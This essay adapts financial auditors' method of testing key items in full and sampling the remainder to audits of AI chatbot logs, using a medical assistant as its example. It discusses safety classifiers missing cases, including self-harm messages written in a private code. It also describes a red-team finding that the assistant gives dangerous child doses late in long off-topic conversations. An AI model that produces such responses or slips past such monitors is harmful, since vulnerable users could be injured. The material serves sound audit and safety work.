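# Testing key items in full and sampling the remainder as a method for AI audits

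## How financial auditors combine key items with a sample

Testing key items in full and sampling the remainder is a method of auditing records that are too numerous to check one by one. The auditor examines every item that is too large or too risky to leave to sampling, draws a representative sample from the rest, and combines the two results into one conclusion about the whole set. Financial auditors routinely do this with invoices, payments and equipment purchases. People who audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a similar problem, because a chatbot may answer millions of questions in a year, nearly all of them harmless, and nobody can read more than a small part of the record. Whether the method suits AI audits depends partly on how much of it relies on features that only a ledger has.

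### The terms auditors use

A financial auditor gathers evidence and then gives an opinion on whether financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Auditors in Britain follow the UK editions of the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the country's audit regulator, publishes. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The relevant PCAOB standard here is *AS 2315*, on audit sampling.

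The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)*, the British counterpart, defines the *population* as the entire set of data from which the auditor samples and about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. In a test of receivables, the money that customers owe a company, the population might be every unpaid invoice at the year end. A *misstatement* is a difference between what the accounts show and what they should show, and the PCAOB uses the word for both error and fraud. If the company records an invoice at £12,000 but the customer owes £10,000, the misstatement is £2,000.

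Before testing a balance, the auditor sets its *tolerable misstatement*, which is the most misstatement the balance could contain, together with misstatements elsewhere, without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. In Britain, this amount comes from *performance materiality*, a working limit that the auditor sets below the overall materiality threshold because small misstatements add up and some will escape detection. Under the FRC's sampling standard, tolerable misstatement may equal performance materiality or be lower.

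*Sampling risk* is the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion by testing a sample than by applying the same test to every item. A sample may by chance contain proportionately less misstatement than the whole balance, leading the auditor to accept a balance that is materially wrong. The PCAOB calls this the risk of incorrect acceptance. The opposite mistake, incorrect rejection, mostly wastes time, because the extra work that follows would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. For a given sample design, a larger sample reduces sampling risk.

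*Nonsampling risk* is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than sampling. The auditor may choose a test that cannot find the problem. In the PCAOB's example, asking customers to confirm recorded receivables will not reveal unrecorded ones. The auditor may also examine a faulty document and miss the fault. Testing every item therefore removes sampling risk but does not reduce nonsampling risk. In paragraph .11 of the standard, the PCAOB says that good planning, supervision and professional conduct can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level. This seems more plausible for matching an invoice to a delivery note than for a valuation that depends on judgement. An amendment to paragraph .11, adopted by the PCAOB and approved by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, takes effect on 15 December 2026.

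### Three ways of selecting items

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) covers audit evidence in general and sets out three ways to choose what to test, which auditors can use alone or in combination.

The auditor can select all items. This makes sense when the population consists of a few large items, when there is a significant risk and other tests don't provide enough evidence about it, or when a computer has done the same calculation thousands of times and another computer can redo it at low cost. The auditor can also select all the items in one subgroup, called a stratum.

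Auditors can use their judgement to select specific items that are high in value, suspicious, unusual or prone to risk, or that have a history of error. They call these *key items*. They can also select specific items by taking every item above a certain amount, or by picking a few transactions to learn how the business works.

The remaining option is audit sampling, in which every item has a chance of selection. It is the only option that lets the auditor project results to untested items. The FRC states that results from testing specific items cannot be projected to the entire population and provide no evidence about the remainder.

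Auditors can't use the error rate among key items to estimate the error rate in the rest, because they chose the key items for being different. The company's own staff may have checked large invoices more closely, leaving fewer mistakes per pound, while suspicious invoices may contain more. *Audit Sampling* (Ang, 2013) gives the example of an auditor who tests all sales above S$10,000. The auditor has tested that entire sub-population but has no basis for projecting the result to the smaller sales.

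An auditor who has examined most of an account's value may still need to sample the rest. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, the opening chapter of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) audit sampling guide, which many firms follow, gives an example. A company has bought $2 million of fixed assets in the year. Five purchases for a plant expansion account for $1.6 million, and 400 small ones make up the other $400,000. The auditor examines the five in full, which covers 80% of the value. Whether to sample the 400 depends on the tolerable misstatement and on the risk in the remaining $400,000, not on the 80% already covered. No sample is necessary if other work on the small purchases has already produced enough evidence, or if the auditor judges that any misstatement among them would be immaterial. If the auditor wants more evidence about the small purchases, it has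 to come from those purchases and not from the five large ones.

### AS 2315 applied to a set of receivables

Suppose that a company's receivables come to £10 million and that the auditor has set tolerable misstatement for them at £300,000.

Under paragraph .21 of the PCAOB's standard, the auditor individually examines items for which accepting some sampling risk is not justified. The standard's example is an item whose potential misstatement could by itself equal or exceed the tolerable amount. Twelve of the company's invoices total £6 million, an average of £500,000 each. One fictitious invoice of that size would exceed the tolerable amount, and a sample of one invoice in ten would miss it nine times out of ten. The auditor therefore examines all twelve and samples only from the *remainder* (auditors also call it the residual population), which is worth £4 million.

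Under paragraph .18A, the tolerable amount for the remainder should ordinarily be lower than the amount for the whole balance. The £300,000 has to cover misstatement in all £10 million. If the auditor used the full £300,000 to plan the sample of the £4 million, there would be no allowance left for misstatement in the twelve large invoices. The auditor might therefore plan the sample around £240,000 and keep £60,000 for those invoices. The sample would then need to be larger, because a lower tolerable amount takes more evidence to support.

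Auditors also need to check that the list is complete before they sample from it. If a company ships goods but never invoices the customer, the sale is not on the list of receivables, and auditors cannot find it by sampling from that list. The PCAOB's remedy is to sample from a source that would include the missing item, such as shipping documents.

Paragraph .24 requires the auditor to choose a sample that can be expected to represent the items it comes from, so every item must have an opportunity to be selected. Auditors use "representative" in a narrower sense than most people do. The AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* uses the word to mean that the auditor selected the sample without bias, regardless of its size, and applies it to the sample as a whole, not to individual items. The term generally covers only how often misstatements occur, not what kind they are, so an unusual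 misstatement in the sample may well point to other unusual ones outside it.

Random selection is the obvious way to get such a sample. The PCAOB and the FRC also allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor follows no structured technique but tries to avoid conscious bias, something people are not very good at. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2023), a study of sampling at seven large audit firms, found teams that had recorded their method as "random" when they had chosen haphazardly, and the firms agreed to consider making random selection the stated preference. Auditors can also give each pound, rather than each invoice, an equal chance of selection, which is called monetary unit sampling.

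The auditor now has a sample of invoices worth £400,000 and tests each of them. If the paperwork for one is missing and the auditor cannot test it in another suitable way, the FRC's standard requires the auditor to count it as misstated, so that a company cannot improve its result by losing documents.

Paragraph .26 contains the arithmetic. The twelve large invoices contain £40,000 of overstatement. The auditor examined all of them, so this figure needs no projection. The sample contains £5,000 of overstatement and covers a tenth of the remainder by value, so the auditor divides £5,000 by one tenth and projects £50,000 of overstatement for the £4 million remainder.

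| Part of the balance | Recorded value | Value examined | Misstatement found | Misstatement counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve key items | £6,000,000 | £6,000,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 (known) |
| Remainder | £4,000,000 | £400,000 | £5,000 | £50,000 (projected) |
| Total | £10,000,000 | £6,400,000 | £45,000 | £90,000 |

The auditor compares the total of £90,000 with the £300,000 for the whole balance, not with the lower amount used to design the sample.

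Keeping the two parts separate changes the estimate. An auditor who pooled all the invoices examined would find £45,000 of misstatement in £6.4 million, a rate of 0.7%, and would estimate about £70,000 for the whole balance, which is £20,000 too low. The pooled rate understates misstatement in the small invoices because large invoices make up most of the value examined, and their misstatement rate is only 0.67%, compared with 1.25% in the sample.

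Auditors can acceptably project the error in more than one way. The calculation above uses what the FRC calls the ratio method, which multiplies the error rate in the sample by the value of the population. The difference method multiplies the average error per sampled item by the number of items in the population. If the remainder held 1,000 invoices and the auditor sampled 80 of them, the average error would be £62.50 and the projection £62,500. Both projections are estimates, and they differ because the sampled invoices happen to be larger than average.

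The total of £90,000 is £210,000 below £300,000, and that gap has to cover the sampling risk, which comes entirely from the remainder. Each pound of misstatement in the sample adds ten pounds to the estimate for the remainder, so the total would have reached £300,000 if the sample had contained £26,000 of misstatement instead of £5,000. The chance of drawing a sample with £5,000 of misstatement from a remainder bad enough to yield £26,000 on average depends on how many invoices make up the £400,000 sample and how unevenly the misstatement is spread. The result would be much more reliable with eighty invoices than with eight.

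Under the PCAOB's standard, if the tolerable misstatement is $50,000 and the total projected from an appropriate sample is $10,000, the auditor may be reasonably assured that the actual misstatement is within the tolerable amount. If the projected total is just below the tolerable amount, the auditor may conclude that the risk of exceeding it is too high. The standard leaves cases in between to professional judgement. The projected total for the receivables is 30% of the tolerable amount, which is closer to the first case, provided the sample was large enough.

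Under paragraph .27, the auditor also considers the nature and cause of the misstatements. A £5,000 overstatement may come from a clerk who typed a digit twice or from a manager who invented a customer, and the discovery of fraud ordinarily requires the auditor to think more broadly about what else may be wrong. Under the FRC's standard, if the misstatements share a feature, such as a location or product line, the auditor may identify every item in the population with that feature and extend the testing to those items. They are in effect a new group of key items, which the auditor did not think of at the start but found through the sample.

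Auditors can also be tempted to dismiss a misstatement as a one-off and leave it out of the projection. The FRC allows this only in "extremely rare" circumstances. The auditor must do additional work and reach a high degree of certainty that the misstatement does not affect the rest of the population. Even then, the auditor must include the misstatement in the total if the company does not correct it.

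Under paragraph .28, the auditor revisits the assumptions behind the plan. If misstatements are larger or more frequent than expected, the auditor assessed the risk too low and may need to change other tests that relied on the same assessment. For instance, if customers' replies show that many receivables are wrong, the auditor may have to reconsider the controls over sales and cash receipts and the tests of those accounts. The auditor then combines the receivables result with the known and projected misstatements from every other account to evaluate the financial statements as a whole.

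### How firms choose their key items

The standards leave the choice of key items almost entirely to the auditor's judgement. The FRC's reviewers read the sampling methods of PwC, Deloitte, KPMG, EY, Mazars, BDO and Grant Thornton, along with working papers from eight inspections. All seven firms let their teams select and test key items and then sample the rest. Most give guidance on the selection, focusing on high value and signs of fraud. Two firms give much more detail on what can make an item risky, while another two give little guidance, almost all of it about size.

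The working papers were weaker than the manuals. Teams rarely recorded why they had treated an item as key. When they did, the reason was usually "selecting everything over 50% of performance materiality", with little or no explanation of why 50% was meaningful. In one review, however, the FRC saw a team that understood its population well, selected specific items by risk and documented its reasons. The FRC acknowledges that eight inspections are a small basis for conclusions, and they don't show how common these weaknesses are across the profession.

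A threshold of 50% of performance materiality is defensible. If performance materiality is £300,000, the auditor examines every invoice above £150,000. Any fictitious invoice left to the sample could then account for at most half of the tolerable amount, so the sample would have to miss two invoices of that size to reach the full amount. At 25% it would have to miss four, but the auditor would have more invoices to examine in full. The better threshold depends on how many invoices fall just below it and how risky they are, and the files lacked this reasoning. A rule based on size also has weaknesses that changing the percentage does not fix. It does not pick up a £3,000 invoice to a customer who does not exist, and it works badly for understatement, since an invoice recorded at far too low an amount looks small.

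ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out in *Audit sampling and how to improve it* that if auditors take the time to identify the risky items, the remaining population is lower risk and the sample from it can be smaller. But if an auditor leaves risky items in the remainder and believes they are gone, the sample will be too small.

The firms' formulas for sample size cause less trouble than the inputs audit teams choose. When the FRC entered the same scenario into all the firms' calculators, the sample sizes ranged from 71 to 79. The scenario had a population of £31.5 million, performance materiality of £1.2 million, a significant risk, and no evidence from controls or other procedures. The inspections found errors in the inputs, especially where teams overestimated how much evidence they already had from other work, which most firms express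 as a confidence percentage. These teams then tested too few items to support a conclusion.

Auditors of AI systems often examine high-risk cases through *adversarial testing*, or red teaming, which is a search for inputs that make the system fail. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts that produce a failure. This rate does not show how often the system fails in ordinary use.

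## Dividing an AI system's cases into key items and a remainder

Suppose an auditor is examining a chatbot that answers medical questions from the public. The chatbot logged 1,000,000 conversations in the audited period, and the audit criterion allows at most 500 severe failures among them. A severe failure is a response that could lead to death or lasting injury, either because the advice is dangerous or because it leaves out something vital, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. The auditor wants to read all of the riskiest conversations and sample the rest. In an audit of receivables, the company provides a list of invoices with an amount beside each one, but here the auditor first has to decide what belongs on the list, what counts as one entry, and what to use instead of the amount.

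### Three possible populations

The auditor could try to draw a conclusion about the conversations people have already had with the assistant, those they will have next year, or every conversation anyone could have with it.

An AI system's past conversations are the closest thing it has to a ledger. A computer can number them, say from 1 to 1,000,000. If the auditor takes out 5,000 as key items, 995,000 remain, and the auditor can give each of those a chance of selection.

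Even a complete log may mix several systems. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied conversations that 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated, covering December 2022 to February 2026. They found 15,555 conversations about health and had an AI judge score the safety of the responses. The share of these conversations with a high-risk response rose from GPT-3.5 through to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. This doesn't prove that the models got worse, because users may have asked harder questions as they came to trust the product. But a single failure rate for the whole period would not describe any one model. An auditor with a log like this should either limit the population to the version now in service or report on each version separately.

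Most people who pay for an audit probably care about expected future use, but the auditor can't list next year's conversations, count them or draw one at random. The best the auditor can do is use last year's log as a stand-in and argue that next year will be similar, which may be false if, for example, the mix of users changes. That argument needs its own evidence, and a bigger sample from the log doesn't strengthen it.

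The set of every possible input is an even worse choice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10 to the power of 80 different 20-word messages. The bigger problem is that a failure rate requires some weighting of the inputs, and possible inputs don't come with one. If every string of words counts equally, the failure rate is close to zero because almost all the strings are gibberish. If only the prompts in a test set count, the rate depends on who wrote the test set. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) cautions that its main data, 1,250 prompts and responses, don't estimate how common harm is in natural traffic, because annotators wrote the prompts to cover four kinds of harm at four levels of severity. Testers can search possible inputs and prove that a failure exists, but the search leaves no definite remainder to which they could project a result.

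### What counts as one case

An invoice stays the same each time an auditor reads it, but a language model usually generates its answers partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all the randomness, 5% to 12% did. Some of the variation came from the judge rather than the model, since two AI judges that labelled the same responses agreed on only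 89.1% of them. Larsen's models were small and his prompts were blunt, so his percentages are not reliable estimates for a commercial health assistant, but an auditor still has to allow for the effect in any system that picks words by chance.

The failure rate per prompt and the failure rate per response are different numbers. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts 20 times each, and ten of the prompts fail once each. The failure rate is then 10% per prompt but only 0.5% per response (10 of 2,000).

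In an audit of a log, a case is the conversation as it took place, including the response the user received. The auditor should read the stored response rather than send the prompt again, because the user never saw the new response and the developer may have changed the model since. Sending the prompt again is useful for learning how often the model would fail if other people asked the same thing.

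The auditor also has to choose whether to count messages, conversations or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, between a fifth and just over a quarter of health conversations in each country contained a high-risk response, but more than half of the users had received at least one.

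A tolerable count of 500 is ambiguous until the auditor decides what counts as one case, because 500 bad messages might all occur in 100 conversations. For the health assistant, one conversation is one case, and it fails if any response in it is a severe failure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella likewise score a conversation by its worst response. This rule suits a search for severe failures, but longer conversations have more chances to fail.

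### What can stand in for a recorded amount

The auditor knows the amount on an invoice before testing it. The amount limits how much the company can have overstated that invoice, and the auditor can add it to other amounts. No single feature of a conversation has all three of these properties.

Severity of harm is the obvious criterion for choosing key items, and researchers have published many scales for it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated bad medical recommendations using the World Health Organization's classes, which run from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a five-level scale for AI harms of all kinds, on which 1 to 99 casualties count as level 3. One patient's death is therefore at the top of the first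 scale but in the middle of the second. An auditor who used the second scale and treated levels 4 and 5 as key would leave every conversation in which a single patient might die in the remainder. *BingoGuard* (2025) avoids some of this trouble by defining four levels separately for each of 11 topics, so a level 4 in privacy doesn't have to be comparable to a level 4 in violence.

These levels are ranks, so auditors can't add them as they add pounds, and two moderate injuries don't equal a death. The auditor therefore can't project a total severity to the remainder and has to pick a cut-off and count the failures above it, which is why the criterion for the health assistant is a number of severe failures. The cut-off loses information, since 400 deaths and 400 lasting injuries would both pass.

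Some harms never reach the cut-off. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten incidents. Two of these were the spread of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots. Regulators had clearly treated both as severe, but each scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine the categories.

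A more basic problem is that the auditor chooses key items before reading the responses, and so can rate only the request, by how much damage a bad answer could do. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* rates requests and responses separately and defines "drift from safe prompts" as the share of harmful responses that followed prompts rated safe. Auditors who select key items by the apparent danger of the request will miss all of these responses. Medical examples are easy to imagine. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) lists real patient questions such as "How many pills of ibuprofen can I take?" and "What does a low pulse possibly indicate?" Both sound routine, but a direct answer to the first is a dose, and the person who asks the second may need urgent examination.

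A computer could instead scan the responses for signs of danger. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists language to look for, including doses, instructions to stop or start a treatment, advice on whether to seek emergency care, and high-risk drugs such as insulin. The paper treats this language as a sign of risk, not proof of error, and auditors should treat key items the same way.

A scan for dangerous words can't find a missing warning. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on 1,100 tasks built from doctors' written consultations with specialists. Specialists had rated each possible action, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. The questions came from doctors, so the proportion may differ when patients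 ask. If it is similarly high, the auditor should select conversations mainly by subject rather than by alarming words in the response.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, grades responses on a four-level scale that combines how severe the content is with how likely it is to cause real harm. A scale like this is reasonable for comparing two models but poor for choosing key items, because an unlikely catastrophe can get a middling score, and those are the cases an auditor least wants to leave to sampling.

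*Exposure* is the second possible criterion, which can mean how many people a failure reaches or how vulnerable they are. Counting people works well when a system gives the same answer to everyone. Gomez and colleagues describe the European Union's rules on IT incidents in finance, where one threshold is 100,000 affected clients. A threshold like this would identify no key items among private medical conversations, because each conversation usually reaches one person.

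The user's vulnerability matters more here. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their judge rescore the same responses with a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that the judge had rated safe in isolation turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking subjects to one of the riskiest, because heavy lifting, though fine for most people, is dangerous for someone recovering from surgery. To use this criterion, the auditor needs to link conversations to users, which the developer may have good privacy reasons not to allow.

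For agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending email, the auditor can look at the permissions the system holds. These are the nearest equivalent to the amount on an invoice, because the auditor knows them in advance and they limit the damage an agent can do. An agent with a spending limit of £200, for example, can't spend £2,000. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. An auditor who relied on permissions would find nothing to examine in a system that only talks, such as the health assistant.

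The remaining criterion is *earlier incidents*, the AI counterpart of an account with a history of error. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which had 1,498 incidents in June 2026, with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. For one product, the developer's complaints file would be more useful. Both sources contain only failures that somebody noticed and traced to an AI system, so a patient who took the wrong dose without reporting it is probably in neither. An incident is therefore a good reason to add a subject to the key list, but the lack of one is a weak reason to leave a subject off.

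For the health assistant, the auditor selects key subjects by the worst harm a bad answer could plausibly cause, then adds subjects from the complaints file. The key subjects are doses for children, overdose and self-harm.

### Two cases that are hard to classify

Thousands of people ask the assistant for the normal daily dose of a common painkiller, and a correct answer is harmless for almost all of them. One of these users had written two days earlier, in a separate conversation, that he no longer wanted to live.

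OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this kind of request, which looks ordinary until someone reads it beside an earlier one. To address this, OpenAI has a model write short notes about past warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. An auditor choosing key items has the same difficulty, because the painkiller question has low severity on its own. Complaints about painkillers might put the whole subject on the key list, but then the auditor would have to read thousands of harmless questions to reach this one.

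A better rule would use the user's other conversations. The auditor could mark as key any question about medicines from a user who had shown signs of self-harm in the previous 30 days. Each case is still one conversation, so the count stays at 1,000,000, but the auditor reads each of these key conversations together with the user's earlier ones.

This division won't catch everything. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined logs from Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, and found a user who had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, the product's safety classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) did not flag the messages, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. If someone spreads a plan across several accounts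 or companies' chatbots, no single log contains enough to reveal it.

The second hard case is an agent that handles repeat prescriptions for a clinic. In one task of 200 actions, it opens records, checks dates, drafts letters, and then sends a pharmacy an order with the wrong dose. The auditor should judge the task by its riskiest action, just as they would judge a conversation by its worst response, because averaging the risk of all 200 actions would lead them to conclude that the task is safe.

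If any irreversible action makes a task a key item, nearly every long task can become one. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 10 actions would contain at least one irreversible action about 8% of the time, and a task of 200 actions about 80% of the time. Real irreversible actions surely cluster in certain kinds of task, so 80% is probably too high. Even so, the auditor may need a narrower rule, such as counting only irreversible actions that no person approved beforehand.

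An auditor who treats each action as a case may lack the context to judge it, because whether an order is wrong may depend on a record that the agent misread 50 steps earlier. Drawing actions at random also overrepresents long tasks, since a task with 200 actions has 200 times as many chances of selection as a task with one. Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its sample. The company had to work with single actions because it has no reliable way to link requests from its business customers into complete tasks. An auditor of the prescription agent would therefore need the clinic's logs as well as the model provider's.

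### How many key cases the classifier misses

The auditor can't read all 1,000,000 conversations to find the key ones, so software has to select them. Simple rules pick out conversations that mention both a medicine and a child's age or weight. A classifier looks for signs of overdose and self-harm. Together they mark 5,000 conversations as key and leave 995,000 as the remainder.

Some conversations in the remainder will belong with the key items. Suppose the rules and the classifier together catch 90% of the truly key conversations, and all 5,000 they mark are key. Then the log contains about 5,556 key conversations (5,000 divided by 0.9), and about 556 of them are in the remainder. The number missed is sensitive to the catch rate, called *recall*.

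| Recall | Truly key conversations in the log | Left in the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,051 | 51 |
| 95% | 5,263 | 263 |
| 90% | 5,556 | 556 |
| 85% | 5,882 | 882 |
| 54% | 9,259 | 4,259 |

If all 556 were severe failures, they alone would exceed the tolerable count of 500. That is very unlikely, but the auditor doesn't know what share of them are severe failures and may have planned too small a sample of the remainder.

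The study of Ash is the best evidence available on whether 90% is realistic, though several of its authors work for the company that makes the product. Stamatis and colleagues took 20,000 random conversations and had an AI judge read each four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. The product's own classifier had already caught 456 of the conversations the judge flagged. Clinicians read the other flagged conversations and confirmed 80 genuine cases the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 were genuine, which nobody checked, the classifier had caught only 85% of the genuine cases among the conversations the judge flagged.

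A missed case is not necessarily a failure. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had offered crisis resources without help from the classifier. At the same rate, the 556 missed conversations in the health assistant's log would include about 21 failures. The two systems differ, so an auditor couldn't rely on that figure, but it suggests that the number of failures is far below 556.

The AI judge could also miss cases, so Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing how the judge had labelled them. The clinicians found six cases, all of which the judge had flagged. Recall in the sample was therefore 100%, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. If recall were 54%, more than 4,000 key conversations would be left in the health assistant's remainder. Because key cases are rare, measuring recall precisely requires a very large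 random sample.

The auditor can't measure recall without reading some conversations that the software did not mark. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) presents detectors for warning signs of psychological harm in chatbot conversations. In one check on outside data, annotators read only the responses that the detectors had flagged, and the paper acknowledges that this rules out estimating recall or how common the problem is.

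Checking unflagged cases is practical if they are quick to read. Reviewers for *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) read 4,800 conversations that a language model had labelled non-toxic and a second program had not flagged. They found four toxic ones, or 0.083%. Among 995,000 conversations, that rate would amount to about 829 missed cases, and the study's confidence interval implies a range of about 230 to 2,100.

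Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not check for misses. One of them examined 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk and found a concrete problem in every one. They argue that any cases the judge missed would only make their estimates conservative. They are right, because they claim that the risk is at least as high as they report. An auditor, however, wants to claim that failures do not exceed some limit, and every miss makes that claim less safe.

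Marking a harmless conversation as key does less damage than missing a key one. At the setting that Stamatis and colleagues used, 6 of the 11 conversations that the judge flagged in the random sample were genuine. If the same share of the health assistant's 5,000 were truly key, the auditor would spend nearly half the reading time on harmless conversations, but the conclusion would be just as reliable. OpenAI makes a similar point about rare medical conditions, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. An auditor with enough readers should set the classifier to mark too many conversations rather than too few.

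### Whether the log is complete

Auditors can't find unrecorded bills or uninvoiced sales by sampling what is on the list. The PCAOB suggests checking payments made after the year end, since a payment in January for goods that arrived in December may reveal a bill missing from the December accounts. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* describes a related test, in which auditors take supplier invoices and check that each one appears in the company's report of what it owes.

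The same test works on a conversation log. The auditor needs a record that someone other than the logging team keeps, such as billing data or the web server's count of sessions. If the server handled 1,040,000 sessions and the log contains 1,000,000 conversations, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 40,000. Some may have crashed before the user typed anything. Others may be conversations that users deleted, and someone who asked about an overdose has more reason to delete the conversation than someone who asked about hay fever.

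Researchers who study real conversations usually work with incomplete logs and say so. The Ash study covers only conversations of at least three messages from users who had agreed to share their data. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited users through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them for their chat histories. Auditors with incomplete logs can try to obtain the missing conversations. If they can't, they should narrow the population to the users who agreed to share their data and limit the conclusion to that group.

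Uses that have not yet occurred are a different kind of gap. The January payment reveals the December bill because the purchase took place and left a trace. But if a hospital connects the assistant to its patient records next spring, this year's server counts and billing files won't show it. The auditor has to imagine such uses and test them directly, or limit the conclusion to past uses.

### Who draws the line, and when to move it

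Under AS 2315, the auditor decides which items to examine individually, and the same should hold in AI audits. The developer has to help, because it holds the complaints file and knows what the classifier can detect. But the developer also benefits from a short list of key items, because it means less reading and fewer known failures. The auditor of a health assistant will also need clinicians, and should have them agree on written criteria before they start. When OpenAI asked mental health experts whether responses were desirable, the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

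The auditor should fix the line between key items and the remainder before testing anything, because it is too easy to improve the result by moving the line afterwards. Suppose the auditor samples one in every 100 conversations from the remainder and finds a severe failure in a conversation about a child's dose that the classifier had missed. This failure counts as 100 in the projection. Someone may then point out, correctly, that the conversation was clearly a key item all along. If the auditor moves it to the key group, the failure counts as only one. But the classifier has also missed similar conversations elsewhere in the remainder, and the sampled conversation needs to stay there to represent them.

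The file should therefore record the key subjects and the reason for each, the classifier's version and threshold, the number of conversations the classifier marked, and an estimate of how many it missed. It should also explain the choice of threshold, just as the file in a financial audit should explain a cutoff of "50% of performance materiality".

Stamatis and colleagues show how to change a threshold openly, by reporting the change, the reason for it and a check on its effect. In September 2025 they sent a conversation to clinicians if the AI judge had flagged it in at least one of four readings and the product's classifier had not caught it. This was more work than the clinicians could sustain, so in December the researchers required flags in three of the four readings. Workload alone is not a good reason to examine fewer dangerous cases, but the researchers could use the September results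 to check what the stricter rule would have missed. The judge had flagged 318 conversations only once or twice that month, and none turned out to be a case in which the user had received no crisis resources.

Sometimes the sample gives the auditor a good reason to change which cases count as key items. Suppose that three failures in the sample all concern medicines in pregnancy, which nobody had thought to treat as a key subject. As with misstatements that share a feature, the auditor can write a rule that picks out every conversation on that subject, whether or not the assistant failed in it. The auditor then applies the rule to all 995,000 conversations and reads every one it finds. The auditor can't move only the three failures into the key items.

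Even the proper procedure is biased. The auditor has redrawn the line between key items and remainder around failures that happened to appear in the sample, so the rest of the sample will tend to have a lower failure rate than the conversations it came from. A fresh sample from the new, smaller remainder removes the bias. If there is no money for one, the auditor should also report the result under the original line.

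## What adversarial testing of the key cases can show

An auditor can never finish testing a risky subject, because someone can always ask about it in another way and the answers vary. By contrast, there is nothing left to test on an invoice once the auditor has matched it to the order, the delivery note and the customer's payment.

The auditor of the health assistant can read all 5,000 logged conversations that the software marked as key, or have testers search for new failures in the same subjects. Reading the log gives a count of past failures, while a search shows only that certain failures are possible. Financial auditors don't need to separate the two, because an invoice is a fixed record with no further behavior to test.

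### Reading every logged key case

Clinicians read the 5,000 key conversations and find 15 severe failures. These are known failures, like the £40,000 of overstatement in the twelve large invoices, and the count is exact except for the clinicians' mistakes.

A second reader helps to estimate how many failures were missed. Suppose two clinicians read the whole log separately. The first finds 13 severe failures and the second finds 12, with 10 on both lists, which makes 15 different failures. A third clinician confirms them all. The second reader caught 10 of the first reader's 13, or 77%. If she caught the same share of all the severe failures in the log, her 12 imply a total of about 15.6, so the pair probably missed one at most. This estimate is too low if some failures are hard for everyone to see, as a missing warning may be.

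Reading 5,000 conversations twice takes a lot of work, and many auditors will want to use an AI judge instead. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier flagged 97.4% of the responses that people had labelled harmful, while three general chat models flagged between 6% and 65%. At those rates, the best of the three chat models would find about 10 of the health assistant's 15 failures, and the worst would find about one.

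False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the failure rate a judge reports is the true failure rate times the share of failures it catches, plus the rate of good responses times the share of those it wrongly flags. A judge that caught all 15 failures but wrongly flagged 1% of the other 4,985 conversations would report about 65 failures, and 50 of them would be false. An auditor could reasonably use such a judge to decide what clinicians read first, but the figure of 15 has to come from the clinicians.

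### Searching for new failures

The auditor then commissions four campaigns of 50 prompts each against the version of the assistant now in service. A *campaign* is one complete adversarial search from a fresh start, in which each attempt may build on the last. Three of the campaigns find nothing. In the fourth, the tester's first ten prompts get safe answers. Then she discovers that the assistant gives dangerous doses for children when the question comes late in a long conversation about something else. Her other 40 prompts are variations of this, and all of them produce severe failures.

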